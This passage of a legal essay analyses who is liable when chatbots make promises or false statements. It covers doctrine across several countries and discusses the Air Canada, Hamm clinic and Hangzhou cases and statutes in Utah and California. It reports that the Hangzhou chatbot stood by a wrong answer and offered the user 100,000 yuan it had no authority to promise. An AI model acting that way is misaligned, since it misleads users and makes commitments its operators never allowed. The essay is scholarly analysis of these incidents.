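# Who Is Responsible When a Chatbot Makes a Promise, a Threat or a Defamatory Claim?

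## What the law normally asks about a speaker's state of mind

Companies use chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, to answer customers, and search companies use similar software to summarise what the web holds on a topic. The best-known chatbots now run on large language models, which compose a new reply to each message instead of picking one that an employee wrote in advance. The reply may read as an offer of a refund, an accusation against a named person, or a threat. Which person or company is responsible for it is a question of attribution, the legal step of treating a machine's output as somebody's act or statement.

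Courts in Canada, China, Germany and the United States have begun to decide who is responsible for what chatbots say, mostly using rules made for human speakers. Those rules differ in how much the speaker's state of mind matters. A man who offers to sell his car as a joke may be bound by the sale if the buyer had good reason to take him seriously, but a man who repeats a falsehood he honestly believes does not commit fraud. No human chooses a chatbot's words, so responsibility for them depends a good deal on which kind of rule applies.

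### How a chatbot produces a statement, and who stands behind it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The developer, meaning the company that builds or trains the model, runs the function over a very large amount of text and adjusts the numbers until the words that really came next receive higher probabilities. Further training favours the kinds of reply that human raters prefer. When somebody types a question, software picks a likely next word or fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the function again, repeating this until the reply is complete. This procedure produces fluent text more reliably than true text. A model can describe a refund policy or criminal conviction that never existed in the same tone as a real one. Engineers call such a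 false statement, presented as fact, a hallucination. Many chatbots now search the web or a company's files before they reply, which makes hallucinations rarer but does not eliminate them.

The developer is often a different company from the deployer, the business or person that puts the model to use, for example on a customer-service page. The deployer usually writes standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and chooses which documents the model can draw on. The user is the person who types to the chatbot and reads its reply. All three affect what the chatbot says, and the user's question may be innocent or a deliberate attempt to get an absurd answer. But normally nobody at the developer or the deployer sees the reply before the user does. Google is both developer and deployer when it puts its own models into its search engine. Some deployers run an AI agent,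 a system that takes actions such as sending messages or buying goods. An AI agent is not automatically an agent in the legal sense.

### Promises

Philosophers dispute whether a machine can promise anything, but contract law in common-law countries, whose legal systems derive from England's, can largely avoid the question. A contract there needs an offer, an acceptance, an intention to create legal relations, and consideration, which is the thing of value each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Courts apply the objective theory of contract, under which they judge intention by what words and conduct reasonably convey, not by what a party privately intended.

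The Supreme Court of Canada restated the theory in 2021, in a lawsuit by five members expelled from an Ethiopian Orthodox congregation in Toronto, who alleged that the church had broken its own rules. The court asked whether a reasonable person would conclude from the parties' conduct that they intended to be legally bound, not what anyone privately had in mind. It found no sign of that intention in an application to join a church. The test depends heavily on context. Courts often assume that spouses or friends do not intend their informal agreements to be legally binding, but an agreement about someone's home or livelihood suggests that the parties do.

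In Virginia in December 1952, after some drinking, A. H. Zehmer wrote out a paper selling his 471.6-acre farm to W. O. Lucy for $50,000, and he and his wife signed it. Zehmer later insisted that he had been joking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia enforced the sale because Lucy reasonably believed the offer was serious. Conduct can also create a contract despite a written requirement for signatures. In *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller* (2010), the UK Supreme Court found that two companies had a contract for two production lines at £1,682,000, although their draft provided that it would not take effect until both had signed and exchanged it, which they never did. They had done the work and made payments as though the contract were in force.

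The objective theory also protects the supposed promisor. The reasonable person is assumed to know what the other party knew, so a buyer who realised that an offer was a joke or an obvious slip cannot enforce it.

Civil-law systems, such as Germany's and China's, rest on comprehensive codes with roots in Roman law. They start from the speaker's will, and a contract consists of declarations of intent, which are expressions of will meant to have legal effect. *Juridical Act* (Schmidt, 2012), an encyclopedia entry, describes the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny's theory that a declaration binds a person because that person willed the result, so a slip of the pen is not binding. Critics objected that commerce could hardly function on such terms, and they based the obligation partly or mainly on the recipient's reasonable trust in the declaration.

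The German Civil Code is a compromise between the two. Under section 116, a declaration is not void merely because the speaker secretly did not mean it. A seller who writes €19 when she meant €91 may avoid the declaration (cancel it from the start) if she acts without undue delay after discovering the error. She must then compensate the buyer for what he lost by relying on her word, up to the value the bargain would have had for him, unless he knew or should have known of the mistake. Section 120 extends the same right to a declaration that a messenger or a technical facility transmitted wrongly. This may not fit a chatbot well, because a language model composes the message itself, whereas a telegraph office transmits one that its customer wrote.

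The two traditions differ less in practice than in theory. According to *Interpretation of Contracts* (Vogenauer, 2012), German lawyers shifted at about the turn of the twentieth century from asking mainly what the parties had actually understood to asking what they reasonably ought to have understood. The remaining difference is largely in the remedy. A German seller who misstates a price can often withdraw if she compensates the buyer for relying on it, whereas an English seller can usually withdraw only if the buyer knew or should have known of the error.

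### False statements and threats

A speaker can also be liable without promising anything. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, when the law imposes a duty to take it. A speaker is liable for negligent misrepresentation if they make a false statement without reasonable care, and someone entitled to rely on it does so and suffers a loss. Not every speaker owes this duty. A stranger at a bus stop who misremembers a timetable does not owe it to the traveller, but a company answering its own customers' questions about its own terms usually does. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable on this basis for its chatbot's advice on refunds. To prove carelessness, the claimant need not show what the speaker was thinking, only that a careful person in the same position would have got it right or would have checked.

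Fraud requires more than carelessness. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that to commit fraud a speaker must make a false statement knowing that it is false, without believing it, or recklessly, not caring whether it is true. The directors of a Plymouth tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, but it still needed official consent, which it mostly failed to get. An investor who lost his money sued for deceit, but his claim failed because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote.

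Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to a third person, that harms someone's reputation. Lawyers call the communication publication, and one reader other than the victim is enough, so an answer a chatbot gives to a single stranger can qualify. In the United States, a private person must generally prove at least negligence. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, which means knowing that the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and does not require spite. The US Supreme Court introduced that rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a suit over errors in an advertisement, and also addressed whose knowledge counts. The newspaper's own files held stories that contradicted the advertisement, but the court held that this did not prove the *Times* "knew" of the errors, because the knowledge had to be in the minds of the people responsible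 for publishing the advertisement. English and Canadian law start from a stricter position, under which the claimant need not prove fault and the publisher has to establish a defence. German law takes a middle course for false statements that endanger a person's credit or livelihood. Under section 824 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, someone who spreads such a statement must pay compensation if he should have known it was untrue, even if he did not.

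Crimes, including threats, usually require *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of messages to a musician he had never met, and Colorado's courts convicted him by asking how a reasonable person would take them. In 2023 the US Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that the constitutional protection of speech requires proof that the sender had some awareness of how threatening the messages were, so a reasonable observer's reading, which is enough to form a contract to sell a farm, is not enough to convict. Recklessness is enough, meaning that the sender consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would read the messages as threats of violence. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that a purely objective standard would also silence harmless speakers, who would not risk jail over a misunderstanding.

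| Statement | Required state of mind | Whose state of mind counts |
|---|---|---|
| Promise (common law) | None beyond the intention that words and conduct reasonably convey | Neither side's private thoughts; courts ask how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would understand the speaker |
| Promise (German law) | A will to be bound, judged mainly by the declaration's reasonable meaning; a mistake permits withdrawal against compensation | The person who makes the declaration, who may be a legal agent |
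| Careless false statement | None; lack of reasonable care is enough | Nobody's; courts compare the speaker's conduct with a careful person's |
| Fraud | Knowledge that the statement is false, or recklessness about its truth | The person who makes the statement |
| Defamation (United States) | At least negligence towards a private person; actual malice towards a public figure | The people responsible for publication |
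| Criminal threat (United States) | At least recklessness about the threatening character of the words | The sender |

### Speaking through someone else

Businesses have always made most of their statements through other people, and agency law governs when those statements count as the business's own. A legal agent acts for another, called the principal, and has the power to bind them. Under the standard American summary, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), both must agree to the arrangement, and the agent acts subject to the principal's control. For example, an assistant hired to serve customers in a shop is the shop owner's legal agent.

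Actual authority is power that the principal has given the agent. If a shop owner tells her assistant to take a tenth off damaged coats, he has actual authority to sell one at that discount. Apparent authority is power that an outsider reasonably believes the agent has, because of what the principal said or did. Suppose the owner has privately forbidden discounts but leaves the assistant alone at the till, and he mistakenly quotes £40 for a £50 coat. A customer who buys at that price, with no reason to suspect a mistake, can normally keep the bargain. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency* states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the supposed agent's acts, so a passer-by cannot bind the shop just by walking in and quoting prices.

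Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and apparent authority depends on what the customer reasonably believes the agent is authorized to do. When software takes the agent's place, only the customer's belief is easy to establish.

Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for the wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. If a shop assistant carelessly assures a customer that a ladder will hold his weight, and it collapses, the shop owner must pay even if she trained the assistant well. She does not have to pay if the assistant uses the shop's telephone to slander a romantic rival, because that does not serve her business. The employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, with whatever state of mind that wrong requires. Similarly, in German contract law, where knowledge affects the consequences of a declaration,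 the legal agent's knowledge generally counts rather than the principal's (section 166 of the Civil Code).

### When nobody chose the words

If a chatbot replaces the shop assistant, the rules that depend on outward meaning or on care apply much as before. The customer reads the price on a screen instead of hearing it at the till, and a judge can decide how a reasonable customer would understand it without assuming that the chatbot has a mind. In a negligence case, the judge can examine whether the deployer tested the chatbot, compared its answers with the company's real policy, and corrected known errors.

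Rules that require knowledge or purpose are harder to apply. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that if liability depends on intention, the use of AI programs might escape it altogether. They regard the people who design, deploy and use the programs as the real parties. A court must then find the state of mind in one of those people, or in a company, and sometimes it can. A user who asks a chatbot for a menacing letter and posts it has the guilty mind, and a manager who learns that a model keeps accusing a named man of a crime but leaves it running unchanged may have the required knowledge. In many cases, though, nobody at the developer had heard of the person defamed, the deployer never saw the statement, and the user only asked a question.

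Suing the company does not by itself supply the missing state of mind, because a company has no mind apart from the people who act for it. A plaintiff who has to prove what a company knew about a chatbot's accusation must usually prove what somebody there knew. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body) to the corporation and the Hindu idol, have for two thousand years acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position.

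## Air Canada's refund advice and the duty to give accurate information

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 to a passenger who had acted on wrong advice from its website chatbot. The tribunal, which hears small claims, relied mostly on established law, including the rule on negligent misrepresentation. Lawyers around the world noticed the case because Air Canada appeared to argue that the chatbot, not the airline, was responsible for the advice.

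### The advice and the policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the bereavement rate, a reduced fare for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that passengers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the same website, where the airline stated that it did not grant the rate once the journey was over.

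Moffatt booked the outward flight that day for C$794.98 and the return on 16 November for C$845.38. An airline representative said by telephone on 11 November that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the two discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, a representative conceded that it contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused to pay.

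Moffatt claimed C$880. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case without an oral hearing and issued his reasons on 14 February 2024.

### The five elements

Moffatt did not use the term "negligent misrepresentation", but Rivers interpreted the complaint of having relied on the chatbot as an allegation of it. A claimant must prove five things, each on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

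The company must first owe the claimant a duty of care. Rivers found in one sentence that Air Canada did, because it was selling a service to Moffatt, a consumer. The airline therefore had to take reasonable care that what it told Moffatt was accurate and not misleading. The statement must also be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. This was hardly in doubt, since the linked page contradicted the chatbot and the airline had already admitted as much.

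The third element is carelessness, where the reasoning is weakest. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that it had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. That is a good answer to the charge that Moffatt was naive, but it has little to do with Air Canada's own conduct. Nobody told the tribunal who wrote the chatbot's replies or whether anyone tested them. Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness from the error itself and from the airline's silence. The inference is fair here because the error concerned the airline's own rule, on a subject that customers were bound to raise, and an employee could have caught it by comparing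 the reply with the page it linked to. But if tribunals drew the same inference from every wrong answer, claimants would have to prove very little to establish negligence.

The claimant must also have reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers accepted that Moffatt had relied on it and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of Air Canada's site was accurate and another was not. The airline's best point was the link in the chatbot's answer, which a stricter judge might have expected a customer spending C$1,600 to click. But the chatbot's answer and the linked page both came from Air Canada, and the chatbot's answer, though wrong, addressed Moffatt's question more specifically.

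Rivers calculated the loss by comparing what Moffatt had paid with what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. Air Canada, which knew its own fares, offered no figure, so he assumed that its evidence would not have helped it and accepted the C$380 figure from the telephone call. After adding taxes and charges, he set damages at C$650.88. He added C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. He did not deduct a C$200 coupon that the airline had offered, because Moffatt said they had not accepted it. The damages are C$20 too low. On the decision's own figures, the tickets cost C$1,640.36 and the reduced fares would have come to C$969.48, but Rivers made a C$10 error in adding up each total, both times in the airline's favour. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, the airline said that it would comply with the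 decision.

### The chatbot as a separate entity

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this in effect suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. That narrower argument made the case famous, but the phrase is Rivers's paraphrase. A BBC article quoted it as the airline's own words, and *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quoted the BBC's version.

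Rivers called the submission "remarkable". He reasoned that although a chatbot is interactive, it is still part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from "a static page or a chatbot".

He could have rejected the argument even if he had accepted its premise. A company can speak only through employees, other representatives and the things it publishes, so if it were not liable for any of them it would never be liable for a statement. The law of vicarious liability has long held that a company can be liable for what others do on its behalf. Steve Hedley (2024), a private-law scholar, started a discussion of the ruling, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, on an email list for specialists in the law of obligations, and the participants who took up this point agreed with the result. Matthew Hoyle (2024), an English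 barrister, wrote that even if the chatbot were a legal person, Air Canada had given it apparent authority to answer customers by placing it on the website, just as it would give that authority to an employee in a live chat window. This fits the rule that apparent authority must come from something the principal does. Kelvin Low wrote that a business may make its statements through a fixed program or one with an element of chance, but should expect to be liable if they turn out to be misrepresentations.

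Barry Allan, of the University of Otago, guessed that the airline had borrowed the argument from defamation law, where English courts and, he thought, Canadian ones had held that Google was not responsible for search results its software produced without human intervention. If so, the comparison was weak, because a search engine shows users what other people have written, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was telling the airline's own customer about the airline's own fares. The argument may also not have been drafted by a lawyer. Paul Daly (2024), of the University of Ottawa, pointed out that parties before this tribunal are generally not allowed to use lawyers, and that it is unclear whether the airline's employee had any legal training.

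### Why the claim was not one for breach of contract

A customer might well read the chatbot's reply as a promise that Air Canada would refund the difference if they bought the ticket and then sent in the form within 90 days. The objective theory of contract gives that reading considerable support, and buying the tickets would supply the consideration. But Moffatt did not argue this, Rivers did not consider it, and contract came up only as a defence.

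Air Canada argued that its Domestic Tariff, which contains its terms of carriage, protected it from liability. It described those terms to the tribunal but did not supply a copy. Rivers said a "sophisticated litigant" should know better than to assert what a contract says without producing it, and held that the airline had not proved the defence. He therefore did not decide whether a contract term can defeat the claim of a customer who relied on the chatbot.

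Jack Enman-Beech (2024), writing in the same discussion, thought the airline's case looked weak in contract too. He distinguished two agreements, the website's terms of use and the tariff. Moffatt could have argued that a misrepresentation made under the first led him to enter the second without applying for the reduced fare beforehand. He could also have argued that the tariff's rule against late claims never became part of the contract, because it conflicted with the chatbot's express statement. Enman-Beech relied here on *Tilden Rent-A-Car v. Clendenning*, an Ontario case in which the court refused to hold a customer to harsh small print that the company had not drawn to his attention. English consumers have a more direct route. Hoyle, in a message that Enman-Beech quoted, explained that section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 would make such a statement a term of the contract, and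 that the trader cannot contract out of the section.

Whether a customer sues in tort or contract affects what they must prove and what they can recover. In contract the customer need not show that anyone was careless, and receives the value of what the company promised. Tort damages put the customer back in the position they would have been in without the false statement. For Moffatt the two sums were probably the same, because a passenger who knew the real rule could have asked for the reduced fare before flying. However, Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at the full price. On that basis the loss would have been the full price less whatever the trip was worth, which is much harder to calculate. The two sums differ when a chatbot offers something that the company never provides to anyone, as in the Chinese case of a chatbot that promised a user 100,000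 yuan. Someone who spent nothing in reliance on such an offer would have no loss to recover in negligence.

Enman-Beech also asked whether the airline's position amounted to an admission of fraud, which covers statements made without belief in their truth. He suggested that by disclaiming the chatbot's statements, Air Canada seemed to imply that it did not believe them, which is worse than being careless about them. But denying legal responsibility in 2023 for what the chatbot said in 2022 is not an admission that the airline disbelieved it at the time. Very likely, nobody at Air Canada had formed a view of the statement until Moffatt complained.

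### What the tribunal did not decide

Courts do not have to follow the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decisions. Hedley described *Moffatt* as a low-level decision with the problem "only rather superficially analyzed", though he expected many similar cases to follow. The larger difficulty is that it is unclear how the chatbot worked. Rivers recorded that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. An airline spokesperson later told the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine that the company had developed it before generative AI became available (*Proving AI's misrepresentations*). If the chatbot picked its replies from text that employees had written in advance, as most older ones did, then a person chose the words, and the case differs little from one about a mistake on an ordinary web page.

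Courts had settled that kind of case long before *Moffatt*. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer who has written a treatise on the subject, traced the principle through earlier decisions on programmed computers. In one, a British Columbia judge held that "liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question". The judge had adopted Sookman's own explanation, that a computer is its user's tool and the necessary intention comes from how people program and use it. That explanation fits a program that does what its programmers specified better than it fits a language model, because nobody specified the model's sentence and the most that anyone intended was for it to answer customers' questions. After learning of the spokesperson's statement, Sookman concluded that *Moffatt* offered no insight into how the law would treat chatbots that run on AI.

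He also regretted how little the tribunal had explained about negligence. Air Canada might have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer, though wrong, was not careless. He expects later cases to depend on such evidence. In National Magazine, he asked whether a company that followed established standards would escape liability, and whether customers can reasonably rely on a chatbot's answers if they know that it is an AI system and that such systems make things up. Air Canada does not appear to have relied on any disclaimer on its website, so the tribunal did not have to consider what difference a warning would have made. An American court took up that question in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

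No one brought the company that built the chatbot into the case either. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, told National Magazine that the big unanswered question was whether a developer owes a duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract. A company that loses to a customer over its chatbot might want to recover the money from its supplier, and the customer might then want to sue the supplier directly. Kirsten Thompson, another Canadian lawyer, compared the likely dispute to one between an employer and a staffing agency over a bad temporary worker. The employer blames the agency's choice of worker, and the agency blames the employer's training.

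### A clinic's chatbot in Hamm

A German court has since dealt with several of these questions, in a case about a chatbot that certainly composed its own replies. Aesthetify GmbH, a company near Dortmund, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick and, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), star in a reality show. Neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed recognised further training and passed an examination. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. Asked which specialist title they held, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and, in a third reply, specialists in aesthetic treatments. The last two titles do not exist. Each reply ended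 with an offer to book an appointment.

A consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent Aesthetify a formal warning a week later. The company switched the chatbot off and had an instruction added to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt*, along with a filter that removed the word from replies. It conceded the mistake, calling it a regrettable technical oversight, but refused to sign an undertaking, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims, and the association sued.

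The association relied on the Act against Unfair Competition to seek an order against future claims, not compensation for any patient. Section 5 of the Act prohibits misleading commercial conduct that is apt to make consumers take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and expressly covers false statements about a business's qualifications. A claimant seeking an injunction under the Act does not have to prove fault, so the dispute was largely about whether the chatbot's replies were the company's conduct.

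Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously on the basis of statistical probabilities and no human decided on any particular answer. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this. The court held that the statutory term "conduct" includes acts that a business carries out by technical means. It relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated contracts assembled by software as the act of the company offering the software. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the earlier program had drawn on passages written by people, which a chatbot might not do. They thought this did not matter, because in both cases the software handled each request without human involvement and the company had decided to use it. Aesthetify also had control over what the chatbot told patients, as it had shown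 by easily correcting it after the warning.

This answers the difficulty that *Moffatt* left open. The court conceded that nobody intended the individual replies, but it found the necessary human decision in the earlier choice to operate the chatbot in that configuration. That is enough when liability depends only on whose conduct misled consumers, but not when it depends on what somebody knew or meant.

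Aesthetify's second argument came closer to treating the chatbot as an outsider. German competition law imposes limited duties of supervision on those who create a risk that others will break the rules, such as the operator of an online marketplace with dishonest sellers. Aesthetify argued that these limits applied to it because it could not have foreseen the false answers and its supplier had trained the chatbot only on the company's own accurate texts. The court replied that the limits concern wrongs by third parties, and that a chatbot is not a third party. For similar reasons, it rejected an argument based on a 2013 Federal Court of Justice ruling about Google's autocomplete suggestions. That argument is close to the analogy that Allan had suspected was behind Air Canada's argument.

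The judges added that the company would have lost under its own test. People considering cosmetic procedures care strongly whether their doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify knew this because it advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff. It should have been obvious to the company, and to the contractor that set up the chatbot, that patients would ask the same about its two best-known doctors and that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. Preventing this would have been as easy before the launch as it was afterwards. This explains reasonable care more fully than *Moffatt* does. Under this approach, a company can be liable if it should have foreseen the question and the risk of a false answer, even if it could not have foreseen the exact false statement.

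Finally, Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check their answers. The court knew of no evidence that this is generally true. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. It added that a company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. The court left open whether a company is responsible for an error that a user provokes with a loaded question, since the questions in this case were neutral.

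The court ordered the company to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, or detention of its managing directors. It also ordered the company to pay the association's €260 in warning costs. DLA Piper reported that the ruling held the two doctors liable, but the judgment is against their company. The court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the decision as not yet final in June.

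DLA Piper saw in the two cases a possible trend towards holding companies "effectively" strictly liable, or liable without fault, for what chatbots say on the companies' own websites. That is already the law for injunctions of the German kind, but for damages it is a prediction based on a Canadian case in which the defendant offered no evidence that it had been careful. The firm knew of no comparable American ruling by June 2026. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) likewise found no reported South African case in October, though they thought the reasoning in *Moffatt* could persuade courts there.

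### Statutes that bar the defence

Rivers and the Hamm judges both rejected the defence without special legislation, but two American states have prohibited it by statute. Utah did so first, in a section of the Utah Code, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), that took effect on 1 May 2024. Under that section, it "is not a defense" to a breach of consumer protection law that generative AI "made the violative statement", carried out the unlawful act or served as a means of committing it. A year later, the legislature repealed the section and moved the same rule into a new chapter of the code, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

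The Utah rule applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. Customers can still sue for negligence or breach of contract, but they cannot invoke the rule in those claims. *Utah Enacts AI-Focused Consumer Protection Bill*, published by Mondaq, notes that individuals could not sue under the 2024 law either. The rule also covers only generative AI, which must be trained on data and produce "non-scripted outputs". If Air Canada's chatbot chose among prepared replies, the rule would not cover a Utah company using the same program. Ordinary law would apply instead, and it gives the company no better defence.

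California's AB 316 is much wider. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill with physical harm in mind. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she cited cases in which she said AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". But the law, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, applies to civil claims generally. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it reaches developers as well as deployers. These defendants may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

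The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the argument, though it cited *Moffatt* as a case where one had tried, so the bill was a precaution. Its opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, did not defend the argument but feared that courts would read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify the point, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *AB 316* (2025). The final section expressly permits other defences, evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

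Those exceptions leave much open to dispute. A deployer cannot argue that its chatbot invented a refund policy by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the invention, and the evidence for both arguments will be much the same. The result may depend on how broadly a court defines what had to be foreseeable. Few companies could predict a particular false sentence, but most could predict that customers would ask a certain question and that the chatbot might get it wrong, as the Hamm court thought Aesthetify should have.

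AB 316 also does not change what plaintiffs must prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee stressed that they must still establish every element of their claims, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, agreed that it would not make any case easier to prove. This matters little to a misled passenger, who need only prove carelessness. But a company can still answer a fraud claim by showing that none of its staff knew of the false statement, because that denies an element of fraud without blaming the AI.

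## The 100,000-yuan promise in Hangzhou

Utah and California bar companies from blaming an AI system for what it did. In China, a developer won a lawsuit with the related argument that a promise generated by its chatbot was not the company's, because nobody at the company had made it. The Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, accepted this argument in the first Chinese ruling on a developer's liability for a hallucination.

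### The conversation and the lawsuit

The developer, whose name the court did not release, runs a general-purpose chat application on its own language model. A man surnamed Liang registered for it in March 2025 and accepted the user agreement. On 29 June he asked about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan, and the reply included false information about one of the college's campuses. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a campus that did not exist. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang was asking on behalf of a sibling and that the chatbot gave the wrong location for the main campus.

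When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if it was wrong. He then showed it the admissions information from the college's website. The chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

Liang sued the company on 25 July 2025. He asked for 9,999 yuan in compensation for his losses, not the promised 100,000 yuan, though he relied on both the promise and the false information. The company replied that text generated by a model is not a declaration of intent, that it had taken proper care, and that Liang had lost nothing. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

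The court published a summary on 29 December 2025, and newspapers covered the case in January. The full judgment was still not public in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The most detailed Chinese account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), which 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province, reprinted from the *People's Court Daily*.

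### Why the promise did not bind the developer

Chinese contract law does not require consideration, so it did not matter that Liang had given nothing in return for the 100,000 yuan. He did need a declaration of intent, which under Chinese law only natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations can make. The chatbot therefore could not promise anything itself. That did not decide the case, because Liang was suing the company and needed the chatbot's words to count as the company's.

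The court gave four reasons why they did not:

1. Because the chatbot has no legal personality, it could not be the company's legal agent, its representative (an officer whose acts count as the company's own) or its messenger.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey an intention of its own.
3. Social convention and trade practice did not entitle Liang to rely on a promise that software had generated at random.
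4. Nothing showed that the company had ever expressed a willingness to be bound by the model's output.

The point about legal personality is the weakest by itself, because a machine can deliver someone else's declaration without being a person. The real obstacle was that nobody at the company had decided to offer Liang money, so there was no declaration to deliver.

The court's reasoning about reliance and outward expression is close to the objective theory of contract, under which Liang would probably also have lost. He had just caught the chatbot in an error, and the application warned users that its answers were for reference only, so he could hardly have taken the offer for a considered commitment by the company. He would also have struggled to establish apparent authority, because the company had done nothing to suggest that the chatbot could make such offers.

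According to *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决：承诺无效* (黎, 2026), the court held only that the promise could not count as the provider's declaration "in the circumstances of the case". A chatbot's promise could therefore still bind a company in other circumstances.

### Would the argument defeat ordinary automated sales?

Online shops sell goods without any employee reading the orders. These sales would be void if a contract required a person to intend each message. The Hangzhou court's reasoning does not void them, because the shopkeeper sets the price and the software conveys it. China's E-Commerce Law also provides that a contract made through an automated system binds the party using the system.

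The court's reasoning is harder to apply to a program that bargains. 马 and 钱 (2026), in *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？*, describe a man who listed a used sound card for 1,000 yuan on a second-hand trading platform and agreed to let the platform's AI deal with buyers. The AI accepted 400 yuan. The seller noticed only after a buyer had ordered the card, and he cancelled the order. Nobody had set the price of 400 yuan or told the AI to convey it, so the court's second reason, read strictly, would leave the buyer without a contract.

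But the other facts favour the buyer. By authorising the AI to negotiate, the seller outwardly signalled that he would accept the results, and haggling is normal on such a platform. A buyer who receives an acceptance there has good reason to think it comes from the seller. A court weighing all four reasons would therefore probably find a contract, leaving the seller to plead mistake or claim against the platform.

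So the argument about intent threatens automated commerce only if judges treat the AI's lack of legal personality as decisive. Some short accounts of the ruling encourage that reading. Li (2026) reports in the *Beijing Review* article *Can you sue AI for lying?* that the court deemed the promise "an algorithmic output, not a contract", but the 400-yuan price was an algorithmic output too.

### A service or a product

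Liang also claimed in tort for the false information. Under Chinese law, the producer of a defective product is liable even if it was not at fault, but claimants ordinarily have to show fault under Article 1165 of the Civil Code. The court therefore had to decide whether a chatbot's answers are a product or a service.

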